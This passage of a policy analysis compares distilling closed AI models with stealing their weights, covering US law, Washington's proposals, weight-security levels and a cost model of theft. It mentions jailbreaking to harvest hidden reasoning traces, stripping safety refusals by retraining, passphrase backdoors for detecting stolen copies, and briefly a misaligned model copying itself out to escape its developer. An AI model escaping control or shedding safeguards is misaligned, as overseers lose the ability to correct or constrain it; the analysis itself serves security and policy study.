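Copyright covers expression that a person has created, such as a novel or a program's code. Sokhansanj concludes that it doesn't protect against distillation, because an AI system can't be an author and the law covers its output only if a person contributed enough to it. Hulse, Newby and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that the US Copyright Office took a similar view in January 2025, when it found that a prompt alone is generally not enough. A novelist who heavily rewrites a draft by Claude may own the copyright in the result, but Anthropic wouldn't.

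The developer could argue instead that the student model is an unauthorised copy of the teacher. Hulse and colleagues, writing for the law firm Fenwick, expect this to be difficult because the student may have a completely different architecture and a model consists mostly of numbers. Copyright may not cover those numbers, so it may also fail against someone who steals the weights, even though the thief has an exact copy. It would cover any source code stolen with the weights.

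Sokhansanj thinks patents fit poorly too, because buying answers doesn't require the distiller to use a patented method, and the leading laboratories haven't accused anyone of patent infringement. Hulse and colleagues are much more hopeful. They suggest that a developer with a new kind of teacher model could patent the whole process of generating answers with it and training a student on them, and could also claim the student as a product of that process. If the developer won an infringement case, a court might well order the rival to stop. They cite a study in which about four in five infringement verdicts between competitors led to permanent injunctions.

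The developer would still have to prove which teacher the student had learned from. Hulse and colleagues hope that watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a teacher's text, will one day provide that proof. For now, a patent would be easier to enforce against someone running stolen weights than against a distiller, because running the stolen model would mean using any patented method built into it.

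### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. To win a case, the owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. A stolen weights file easily meets both requirements, because developers keep weights on guarded servers and bribing an engineer to copy them is obviously improper.

Claude's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account, so they are hard to call secret. The federal trade-secret statute also allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the obvious parallel, a company that pays for API access, studies the model and builds a competitor. It also gives the counterargument that distillation targets the model's learned reasoning, a secret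 that cost billions of dollars to create, and not just a finished product. But the student model has its own weights rather than the teacher's internal workings, and it imitates the behaviour that the developer sells.

Fake accounts strengthen the developer's case, because the statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Sokhansanj considers this the best trade-secret argument available but still expects it to fail, because an honest customer could get the same kind of answers, so they aren't secret even when the account is fake.

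*Compulife Software v. Newman* shows how far the trade-secret argument might extend. The defendants had allegedly scraped life insurance quotes from a website on a large scale. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the defendants had taken enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business, and a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead. Sokhansanj points out that the case also involved allegations of copied software code, and that the owner already had a private database. A distiller's questions, by contrast, produce answers that didn't exist before.

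Toner has suggested more narrowly that recreating a competitor's training data might count as taking a trade secret, which partly answers this objection. If Anthropic had a private set of a million programming solutions written by Claude, and a rival got Claude to write nearly the same set again, the case would look more like *Compulife*. But distillers usually choose their own prompts, so they end up with a dataset that the developer never had. Toner's suggestion works best when the distiller recovers something the developer keeps secret.

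Hidden reasoning traces are the best example. Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if distillers could get them. If Anthropic can prove its September accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek harvested Claude's traces, its trade-secret claim would be much stronger than one over ordinary answers. The defendants could reply that the providers had not made reasonable efforts to keep the traces secret, because Matthew Green had told them about the underlying weakness in May. The providers would point to their encryption. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit with a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), but it settled before the court ruled on the claim.

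### Contracts and computer access

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, though the terms of service have done little to deter distillers. Winning may not gain the developer much. The developer can already cut off access to the teacher without going to court, and Hulse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the developer could recover lost profits or get a court to stop the distiller from using the student model. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not cover a company that buys old conversations from other customers.

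The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have, and carries both criminal and civil penalties. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his bad purpose, because he had not entered any part of the system that was closed to him. A customer who trains a competing model on answers from its own account is in a similar position, since it was allowed to get the answers but not to use them that way.

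The result could be different if the distiller gained access by deception. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. The table below is a rough estimate of how these cases would apply to distillation, not settled law.

| How the distiller gets the answers | Breach of contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
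|---|---|---|
| Its own account, in its own name | Likely | Unlikely, after *Van Buren* |
| An account with a false name or location | Likely | Arguable |
| New false accounts after the provider has banned it | Likely | Stronger |
| Another customer's stolen password or key | Uncertain | Strongest, as in *Cuomo* |
| Old conversations bought from other customers | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Someone who breaks into a developer's servers to copy the weights clearly violates the Act. An employee who copies the file for a rival might not if, like the police sergeant, they were allowed to open it. The developer would probably rely on trade-secret law instead.

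CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and handling the payments could be money laundering. These laws are much harder to enforce abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

### Fraud or theft

Sokhansanj concludes that the wrong is getting access by fraud, not learning from the model's answers. He wants the government to help developers share information, pursue the networks that sell fake accounts, and bring computer-fraud cases where the facts support them. He opposes any new property right in a model's output, which would give AI companies control over text that no person wrote. Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects that people should call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking or abuse, because "distillation attack"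 stigmatizes a technique that most of the industry uses.

Many American politicians call distillation theft. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, describes it as "theft of U.S. intellectual property" in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Michael Kratsios, accusing Moonshot in July, said that large-scale covert distillation was aimed at "stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). But in the same statement he praised legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, so he seems to object to the scale and concealment rather than the technique.

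The disagreement is therefore about a rival that distills openly, under its own name, but breaks the terms of service. Pat Harrigan, another Republican congressman, gives an economic reason to object to that too. He told CyberScoop that China can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending, then overtake it if American investment falters (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Harrigan's percentage is a guess, but the harm he describes doesn't depend on fake accounts. His argument supports a new law, but it doesn't show that distillers have broken the existing ones.

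### What Washington has done

The White House issued its memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, Kratsios wrote that foreign campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaking "to expose proprietary information", as quoted by Asia Times. The government would share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum is a policy statement with no binding force, and according to The Next Web it came with no sanctions or other enforcement. In June, President Trump signed a further directive, NSPM-11, which orders the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from foreign theft and distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

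The most ambitious proposal is Huizenga's U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by December, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it.

As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out a "model extraction attack". The department would publish their names, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to put some of them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. That vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns reported in 2026 would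 not trigger it.

The bill defines unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to train another model as an attack if the company evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. A French start-up that used its own name and credit card, but trained a model on Claude's answers, could therefore appear on the same list as a company that had opened 25,000 fake accounts. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) supports new legislation because existing laws are probably too weak against state-linked campaigns, but criticises the bill for relying so heavily on terms of service.

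The bill covers only foreign companies, so it would not affect Elon Musk's xAI, even though Musk testified that the company had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not stop it from buying answers from American models because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access as an export it can control. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to provide AI services to designated distillers, starting with the resellers. It also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate cloud and API access. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would prevent much distillation, though they could punish it.

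Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* reports that, by mid-October, US officials had not used the Entity List against any Chinese developer over distillation. The main new restriction since then, the November licensing rule covered by The Business Times, concerns access to chips. China has opposed sanctions throughout. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that in July China called on Washington to stop politicising trade and technology. At that month's talks, however, Chinese officials were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

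Congress has several milder proposals. In October, Harrigan and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, introduced a bill that would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. A Senate defence bill would bar the military from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. That could exclude American models too. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

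### The double standard

American developers trained their own models on other people's work, usually without asking or paying. Sony and Warner sued Anthropic over copyrighted music in August 2026 (Berkowitz 2026, *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*). Critics ask why a company that learned from other people's writing should be able to stop others from learning from its model's writing. Sokhansanj uses this argument to oppose new property rights, which he thinks would concentrate power in a few companies. China's Commerce Ministry also accuses the United States of a "clear double standard", according to Chen and Li, but its complaint is that American companies distill other models too.

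AI companies generally defend training on published work as fair use, an exception to copyright. They can also point out that collecting public web pages doesn't require inventing customers or evading bans, which the Chinese developers allegedly did. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy over fake accounts, but it doesn't justify a ban on learning from answers that a company bought openly. If learning from a songwriter's lyrics is fair use, it is hard to see why learning from Claude's answers should be theft.

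The musicians have a stronger copyright claim than Anthropic does, because people wrote the songs, while nobody owns the copyright in most of Claude's answers. Anthropic has better claims over broken agreements, false identities and, if it can prove the theft, stolen reasoning traces. Those claims would survive even if Anthropic lost to Sony and Warner, because its own infringement would not entitle Moonshot to use fake accounts.

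## What stolen weights give that outputs do not

Stealing a closed model's weights is more clearly illegal than distilling the model, and it also gives a company more. The company gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces a student model whose ability depends on its own size, pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### The whole model

In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the American research organisation RAND named only two things a thief needs before using stolen weights freely. One is computing power, whose cost RAND put at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens for models of the time. The other is the architecture, the model's basic design, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

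A stolen model performs as well as it does for its developer, including on the abilities that distillation transfers worst. Phi-4 recalled far fewer facts than its teacher, GPT-4o, but someone with GPT-4o's weights would have had its full recall without training anything.

The thief can also read all the output that the API doesn't return. The model runs on the thief's own machine, so the thief sees its full reasoning before any other program can summarise or encrypt it. The thief gets the probability of every possible next token too, including tokens so unlikely that a distiller could buy hundreds of answers without seeing them.

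The thief can also keep training the model from where its developer stopped, instead of starting from a weaker base model. The thief might add a skill the developer neglected or deliberately left out.

### No safeguards and no observers

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without the classifiers that block some subjects.

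A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, so a thief would have to remove it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of an attacker's possible motives, says that further training can remove it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the removal of safeguards as a reason to guard weights, because anyone holding them could then use the model's most dangerous abilities.

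Stealing the weights also lets the thief hide what the model is used for. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes operations tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen that Anthropic says it detected and shut down. Anthropic could do that because the requests passed through its service. If a government hacking unit asks Claude to examine a bank's software, Anthropic can see which bank the unit is interested in, but it couldn't if the unit ran a stolen copy on its own chips.

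### Access that nobody can withdraw

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and were using its models, including Mythos Preview, for more than their assigned work. They had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had taken any weights, but if someone had, closing the account would not have stopped them from using the model.

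Someone who had stolen Fable 5's weights could also have kept using the model during its suspension in June, when distillers and legitimate customers lost access. RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

### A thief is also the best-placed distiller

A thief may still want to distill the stolen model, since a smaller student costs less to run. The thief would have the same advantages Google has when it makes its Flash models from larger Gemini models. No provider could ban the thief's accounts or degrade the answers, and the thief could generate as much text as its chips allowed.

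Above all, someone with the stolen weights could use true on-policy distillation, which customers of a closed API can only approximate because they don't get the teacher's probabilities. The student would have to split text into the same tokens as the teacher.

Training a student could also conceal the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. A student trained on ordinary answers would probably not respond that way, because the phrase would never have come up in its training. An outsider who noticed that the student resembled Claude would probably conclude that the student's developer had bought Claude's answers, as many others allegedly have.

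### Similar sizes, different values

Lambert estimates that the three Chinese developers accused in February took 150 to 400 billion tokens of text from Claude. English text averages about four bytes per token, so this would fill 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Toner estimates that a leading closed model's take up several. At the high end of Lambert's estimate, the text is therefore about as large as Kimi K3's weights and perhaps a third or half as large as a leading closed model's.

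The text is worth much less than the weights because it contains only answers to questions that someone has already asked. A thief with the weights could ask new questions and, at RAND's 2024 rate, generate another 400 billion tokens for under $2 million, this time with full reasoning. A distiller can't work out the weights from the text.

The text also leaves out nearly all of the probabilities the model computes. If the closed model had the same vocabulary as Qwen2.5, it would compute 151,643 probabilities for each token of its answers. At two bytes each, they would take up about 300 kilobytes per token, or 45 to 121 petabytes for the whole collection. That is more than ten thousand times the size of a three-terabyte weights file, from which any of those probabilities can be computed.

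Weights are also harder to take out unnoticed than answers. The developer sells answers, so they leave its servers all day, whereas a file of several terabytes would not normally leave. RAND therefore considers the size of weights an advantage for the defender, and its stricter recommendations include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a three-terabyte file would take 35 days to get out, while about 250,000 tokens of answers could still leave every second. Such a limit makes theft slower and easier to notice but does little against distillation, because the distiller's text leaves with the other customers' answers.

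### What the weights do not give

Banerjee's list begins with two things an attacker would not gain: profit from selling access to the stolen model and much insight into how the developer made it.

#### Training methods

Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about its development. They don't come with the training data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed.

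Banerjee allows one exception. If a developer trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might learn company secrets by asking the model. The reader doubted that current models know how their developers trained them, but thought a thief might infer some of the training data from the weights. Neither gives evidence, and what a thief could learn probably depends on the company. Banerjee also points out that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the training methods too.

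#### The next model

Stolen weights don't improve when the developer releases a better model. Someone who took Fable 5's weights in June would not have had Fable 5.2 in November, though they could have tried to improve the older model themselves. A distiller can switch to the new model the day it goes on sale, if the provider doesn't catch them.

The stolen model may help its new owner do research, however, especially if the developer has never sold it. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast, and thinks a country that is behind could leap ahead by stealing it. No public evidence shows a gain of that size, but the best internal models are better at research than the ones on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable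 than Mythos 5. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, though Zvi suspects that this understates its lead.

Google expects AI to speed up research more through whole systems, in which models work inside a company's own tools and procedures, than through a model alone. A thief would have to build those tools and would need chips to run the experiments the model proposed.

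#### Chips

One machine of the kind Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 might be enough for a team of hackers, but serving millions of customers takes many more. If a machine writes 20,000 tokens a second across all its users, it would need three to eight months to produce 150 to 400 billion tokens for a student model. In distillation, the closed model's developer runs the machines that produce those tokens.

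Banerjee expects a thief to lose money selling public access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and can charge less. If the model was unreleased, Banerjee assumes the developer would respond by releasing it. That assumption has been less safe since Anthropic and OpenAI staff began debating whether to keep their strongest models internal permanently. Even if the developer kept the model internal, the thief would still be short of chips, and a public service would let the developer test for its passphrase.

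The chip shortage also limits what a thief could earn by selling the weights, because the buyer would need its own chips. Banerjee supposes that another country might pay over $100 million for them, but doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. Banerjee's last two cases are activists publishing the weights because they believe in open models, and a misaligned model copying itself out to escape its developer's control.

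### What else there is to steal

Toner lists four targets for someone trying to steal American AI technology: the models themselves, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware designs. Chip designs are of limited use without a factory that can produce them, and Taiwan's TSMC runs nearly all of the most advanced chip factories.

Thieves have already taken valuable material from the other three groups. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage after he copied confidential files, many about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. The data is about as large as a big model's weights, but whoever has it would still need to train a model on it. Toner ranks weights first because a thief who has them can skip that step.

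### How well the leading companies protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, introduced the five security levels that companies and governments now use to discuss the security of model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
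| 2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 5 is mostly an aspiration. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for it, describe it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) as security that could only "plausibly" stop such an operation.

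On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to government hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that both fall below it. The sources are anonymous, but attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the leading companies at about level 3. A company at that level can probably keep out a criminal gang, but not a determined Chinese intelligence agency.

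Both companies had spent much of the year strengthening their defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and protection for weights. OpenAI also paused projects on its Astra model that did not meet the new rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that many of those projects were still on hold and that the changes had come at "great cost".

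Companies stop short of level 4 largely because of the burden it would impose. Google recommends something between levels 2 and 3 even for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because stricter security would slow its research. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and level 4 only for those that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar concern in Anthropic's safety policy, which since February has made some security commitments depend on other companies matching them. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic does recommend level 4 for the industry as a whole.

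In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has built prototypes of heavily isolated systems and plans to start running models in them soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that its models might be able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. Google recommends level 4 for roughly that ability, which could arrive months before Anthropic's deadline.

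## Whether a rival who can distil still has reason to steal

Someone who steals a model's weights gets more than someone who distils the model, but the difference may be too small to justify a theft. This is the substitution claim, and it rests on three premises:

1. Distillation yields most of what the weights would yield.
2. Distillation is cheaper and safer than theft, and a rival can repeat it whenever the developer releases a better model.
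3. What distillation misses will reach the rival soon anyway, or isn't worth the risk of stealing.

Estimates of how much a rival would gain by stealing weights differ widely. Banerjee doubts that frontier weights are worth much to a rival while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

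### What distillation leaves to gain

Nobody has measured how much of a closed model's ability distillers gain, and their accusers give no figure. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the Chinese laboratories' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, argues that many people in Washington overrate distillation. It credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

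These doubts weaken the premise as worded but have little effect on the conclusion. A rival deciding whether to steal cares how far behind it is, whatever the reason. If Zhipu is within five months of Claude, stealing Claude's weights would save it about five months, whether it got that close through distillation or its own engineering. So the premise should cover everything a rival can do without theft, including downloading open-weight models and doing its own research. In that form it holds fairly well for general ability. Most published estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind closed ones, so a rival can't gain years just by stealing a model that is already on sale.

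A rival has more reason to steal if it wants abilities on which it is much further behind than it is on average. These may include the model's memory for obscure facts and its skill on subjects that classifiers block.

Distillation cannot replace theft when the target model is far ahead of anything on sale. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay, argued that trillions of dollars of American investment would count for nothing if China could simply steal the weights or the key research secrets. The essay was about superintelligence, which nobody had built, so no rival could have distilled it.

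### Cheap and repeatable, but not exclusive

Distillation's cost advantage is easy to accept. In *So you want to steal a model?*, the blogger zeetwii roughly estimated the cost of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. At 20 cents per exchange, they came to $30,000 for DeepSeek, $680,000 for Moonshot and $2.6 million for MiniMax. Another blog, ADD / XOR / ROL (2026), points out that without distillation, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would need hundreds or thousands of attempts to produce a reasonable variety of solutions to train on. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers get significantly shorter development times and lower training costs.

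A rival can both distil a model and try to steal its weights. CNAS describes smuggled chips, industrial espionage and distillation as three efforts that China is pursuing at the same time. A company that has paid for millions of Claude's answers could still use Claude's weights if it obtained them. So the low price of distillation discourages theft only by reducing what a theft would add.

Being able to distil a model does reduce the incentive to steal it a little. A state's best hackers have limited time, and stealing a model only slightly better than a free one is a poor use of it. A company caught with stolen weights would also put its other business at risk.

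Distillation is also becoming riskier for the companies that do it. In Wildeford and Bearman's account, these companies went ahead because they expected to lose little compared with what they gained, and they faced no serious consequences when providers detected them. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic's October safeguards have also made its models' reasoning harder to collect.

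A more durable advantage of distillation is that a rival can repeat it each time the developer releases a new model, whereas stolen weights don't improve. But this advantage lasts only while developers keep selling access to their best models.

### Waiting for the rest

If a rival can't distil a model yet, it can wait. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 105 days before the public could buy one, so a rival that waited to distil one would have lost three and a half months, plus the time needed to train on its answers.

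A rival who can distil may still have reason to steal, because some models may never go on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI staff are debating whether to keep their strongest models internal, and those are the ones most likely to speed up AI research.

Banerjee replies that a country caught stealing an American model would face diplomatic consequences, and that the laboratories would tighten their security, so the thief might have only one chance. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard.

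A sensible thief with only one chance to steal weights would save it for a more important model than one anyone can query. It can't wait indefinitely, though, because Anthropic plans to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. So the premise that distillation can substitute for theft is sound for most models and weakest for the few most worth stealing.

An outsider can also reach a withheld model without taking its weights, as a private online group did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, the training-data company. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models too, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A rival with that kind of access could distil a model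 that isn't for sale, though only until the developer noticed.

### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation makes it clearer where the premises matter. It is only an illustration. Let $D$ be the number of months by which the rival still trails the best released model after distilling. Let $U$ be the number of months by which an unreleased model leads the released one. Let $v$ be the value to the rival of having the stolen model one month sooner than it could match it. Finally, let $C$ be the cost of the theft, including the expected penalty. Then

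- stealing a released model pays if $vD > C$;
- stealing an unreleased model pays if $v(D+U) > C$.

Suppose an operation costs $50 million and carries a one-in-four chance of a penalty worth $200 million, so $C$ is $100 million. In the table, the lags of four and seven months come from published estimates, and 3.5 months is Anthropic's 105 days. The other numbers are invented.

| Situation | D | U | v ($ million) | vD | v(D+U) | Worth stealing |
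|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rival close behind | 4 | 3.5 | 10 | 40 | 75 | Neither |
| Rival further behind | 7 | 3.5 | 10 | 70 | 105 | Unreleased only |
| Developer withholds its best model for a year | 4 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 160 | Unreleased only |
| Each month is worth more | 4 | 3.5 | 50 | 200 | 375 | Both |

Distillation lowers $D$ and has no effect on $U$. It can therefore make released models not worth stealing, but a rival may still have good reason to steal unreleased ones.

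The rule also leaves out the chance that a theft fails. If one attempt in three succeeds, the expected gain in the last row falls to $67 million for the released model and $125 million for the unreleased one, and only the second is still enough to justify stealing.

#### Why the gain fades

The rule also overstates the gain from theft because it values every month of the lead equally. A rival that steals a model twelve months ahead of its own keeps improving its own models, so after six months the stolen model is only six months better than what the rival would have had, and after a year it is no better. If the value of a month shrinks along with the gap, the total gain is about half of what the rule gives. That would make the second row's theft of the unreleased model, worth about $53 million, a bad investment.

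The result changes if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. The next table shows how far ahead the theft puts the rival, in months of ordinary progress, compared with not stealing.

| Time since the theft | No effect on research | Research 25% faster | Research twice as fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At once | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 months | 0 | 3 | 12 |

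In the last column, the rival makes 24 months of progress in the first year instead of 12. Its gain from the theft then stops growing, because it would have had an equally good research model by that point anyway. If the model multiplies research speed by $s$, the lasting gain is $(s-1)(D+U)$ months. Banerjee's hypothetical fivefold speed-up would make that 48 months, which is how a theft could erase years of the victim's lead.

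That calculation assumes that the speed-up starts immediately and that the thief has enough chips to run all the extra experiments. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would get a much smaller speed-up. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of its pace from Mythos 5, though it could use the model freely.

Speeding up research is a much weaker reason to steal a released model, because a rival can pay to use it. The three agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. Anthropic's classifiers now block some work on frontier AI, but a rival can still get a lot of programming help from a model without having its weights.

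### Three rivals

The same theft is worth very different amounts to different rivals. These figures are also invented, apart from the lags, which fall within the published range. The break-even lag, $C/v$, is the number of months a rival must be behind for a theft to be worth its cost.

| Rival | v ($ million) | C ($ million) | Break-even lag (months) | D | vD | v(D + 3.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
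| Company selling cheap models | 10 | 500 | 50 | 4 | 40 | 75 |
| State wanting hacking ability | 100 | 300 | 3 | 7 | 700 | 1,050 |
| Laboratory short of chips | 30 | 250 | 8.3 | 6 | 180 | 285 |

#### A company selling cheap models

This rival has little use for the last small gains in quality. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market in which a newcomer buys answers from an established company, trains on them and sells a cheaper model. Each extra token improves the newcomer's model by less than the one before, so the newcomer stops buying when another token would cost more than it brings in. When the established company charges a low price, the newcomer needs a model of similar quality to compete. When the established company charges a high price, the newcomer can distil less and win customers with a lower price.

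Sen and colleagues show why a seller of cheap models may not want a model as good as the teacher. Stolen weights would give the seller a product identical to its competitor's, and the two would compete mostly on price, which favours whoever has more chips. Their result isn't evidence about how good distilled models are, because they assume that the distilled model never equals its teacher.

The company would also risk losing its foreign customers and its access to American technology, which is why $C$ is so high in the table. If it released the model openly, as many Chinese companies do, the original developer could examine the weights. The company could hide the theft by releasing a student model instead, but it would then have to generate all the training text itself. Distilling through the API is nearly always better for this rival.

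#### A state wanting cyber or military ability

A state has more reason to steal weights than to distil. Classifiers block the abilities it wants most, so distillation helps least with them. It needs only enough chips to run the model for a few teams of hackers or analysts, not millions of customers, and it has a strong reason to keep its requests out of an American company's logs. CNAS worries that Chinese models with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos would make intrusions faster and harder to detect, citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that hid inside American critical infrastructure.

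States already get a lot from open-weight models. CNAS cites evidence that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek. Wildeford and Bearman cite a Georgetown study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests, some of them for tools that use DeepSeek's models. They also report that Russian developers have adapted Chinese models for use in Ukraine. These examples show that a free model is good enough for many military jobs, but not how much more a state would pay for a better one.

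For hacking, the value of a month also depends on what defenders do with it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple and Google so that they could find and fix flaws first. If they fix most of them before a state gets hold of the model, $v$ is lower. $v$ would be highest for a model that the developer has told nobody about.

A state could also steal on behalf of its companies. It would bear the risk once, and every laboratory it shared the weights with would benefit. The rows of the table can then be added together, so a theft that is not worthwhile for one company may be worthwhile for the country.

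#### A laboratory short of chips

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. Chinese models trail by months, so Chinese laboratories are making up much of the difference in other ways, including distillation.

Stolen weights would spare such a laboratory a large pretraining run, but it would still be short of chips to run the model. In the table, stealing an unreleased model is worth slightly more than it costs, $285 million against $250 million. After allowing for the shrinking gap, the theft makes a loss unless the model speeds up research, and this rival has the fewest chips to act on the model's research ideas.

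This laboratory has more to gain from stealing methods. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). At that rate it falls roughly threefold each year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips, using methods a year out of date, therefore has in effect about a thirtieth of the leader's computing power. Stealing the newer methods would raise that to a tenth.

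Methods are also harder to protect. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, while methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to attack them and report that the experts they consulted rated recruiting or manipulating people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. They add that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a thief might want both.

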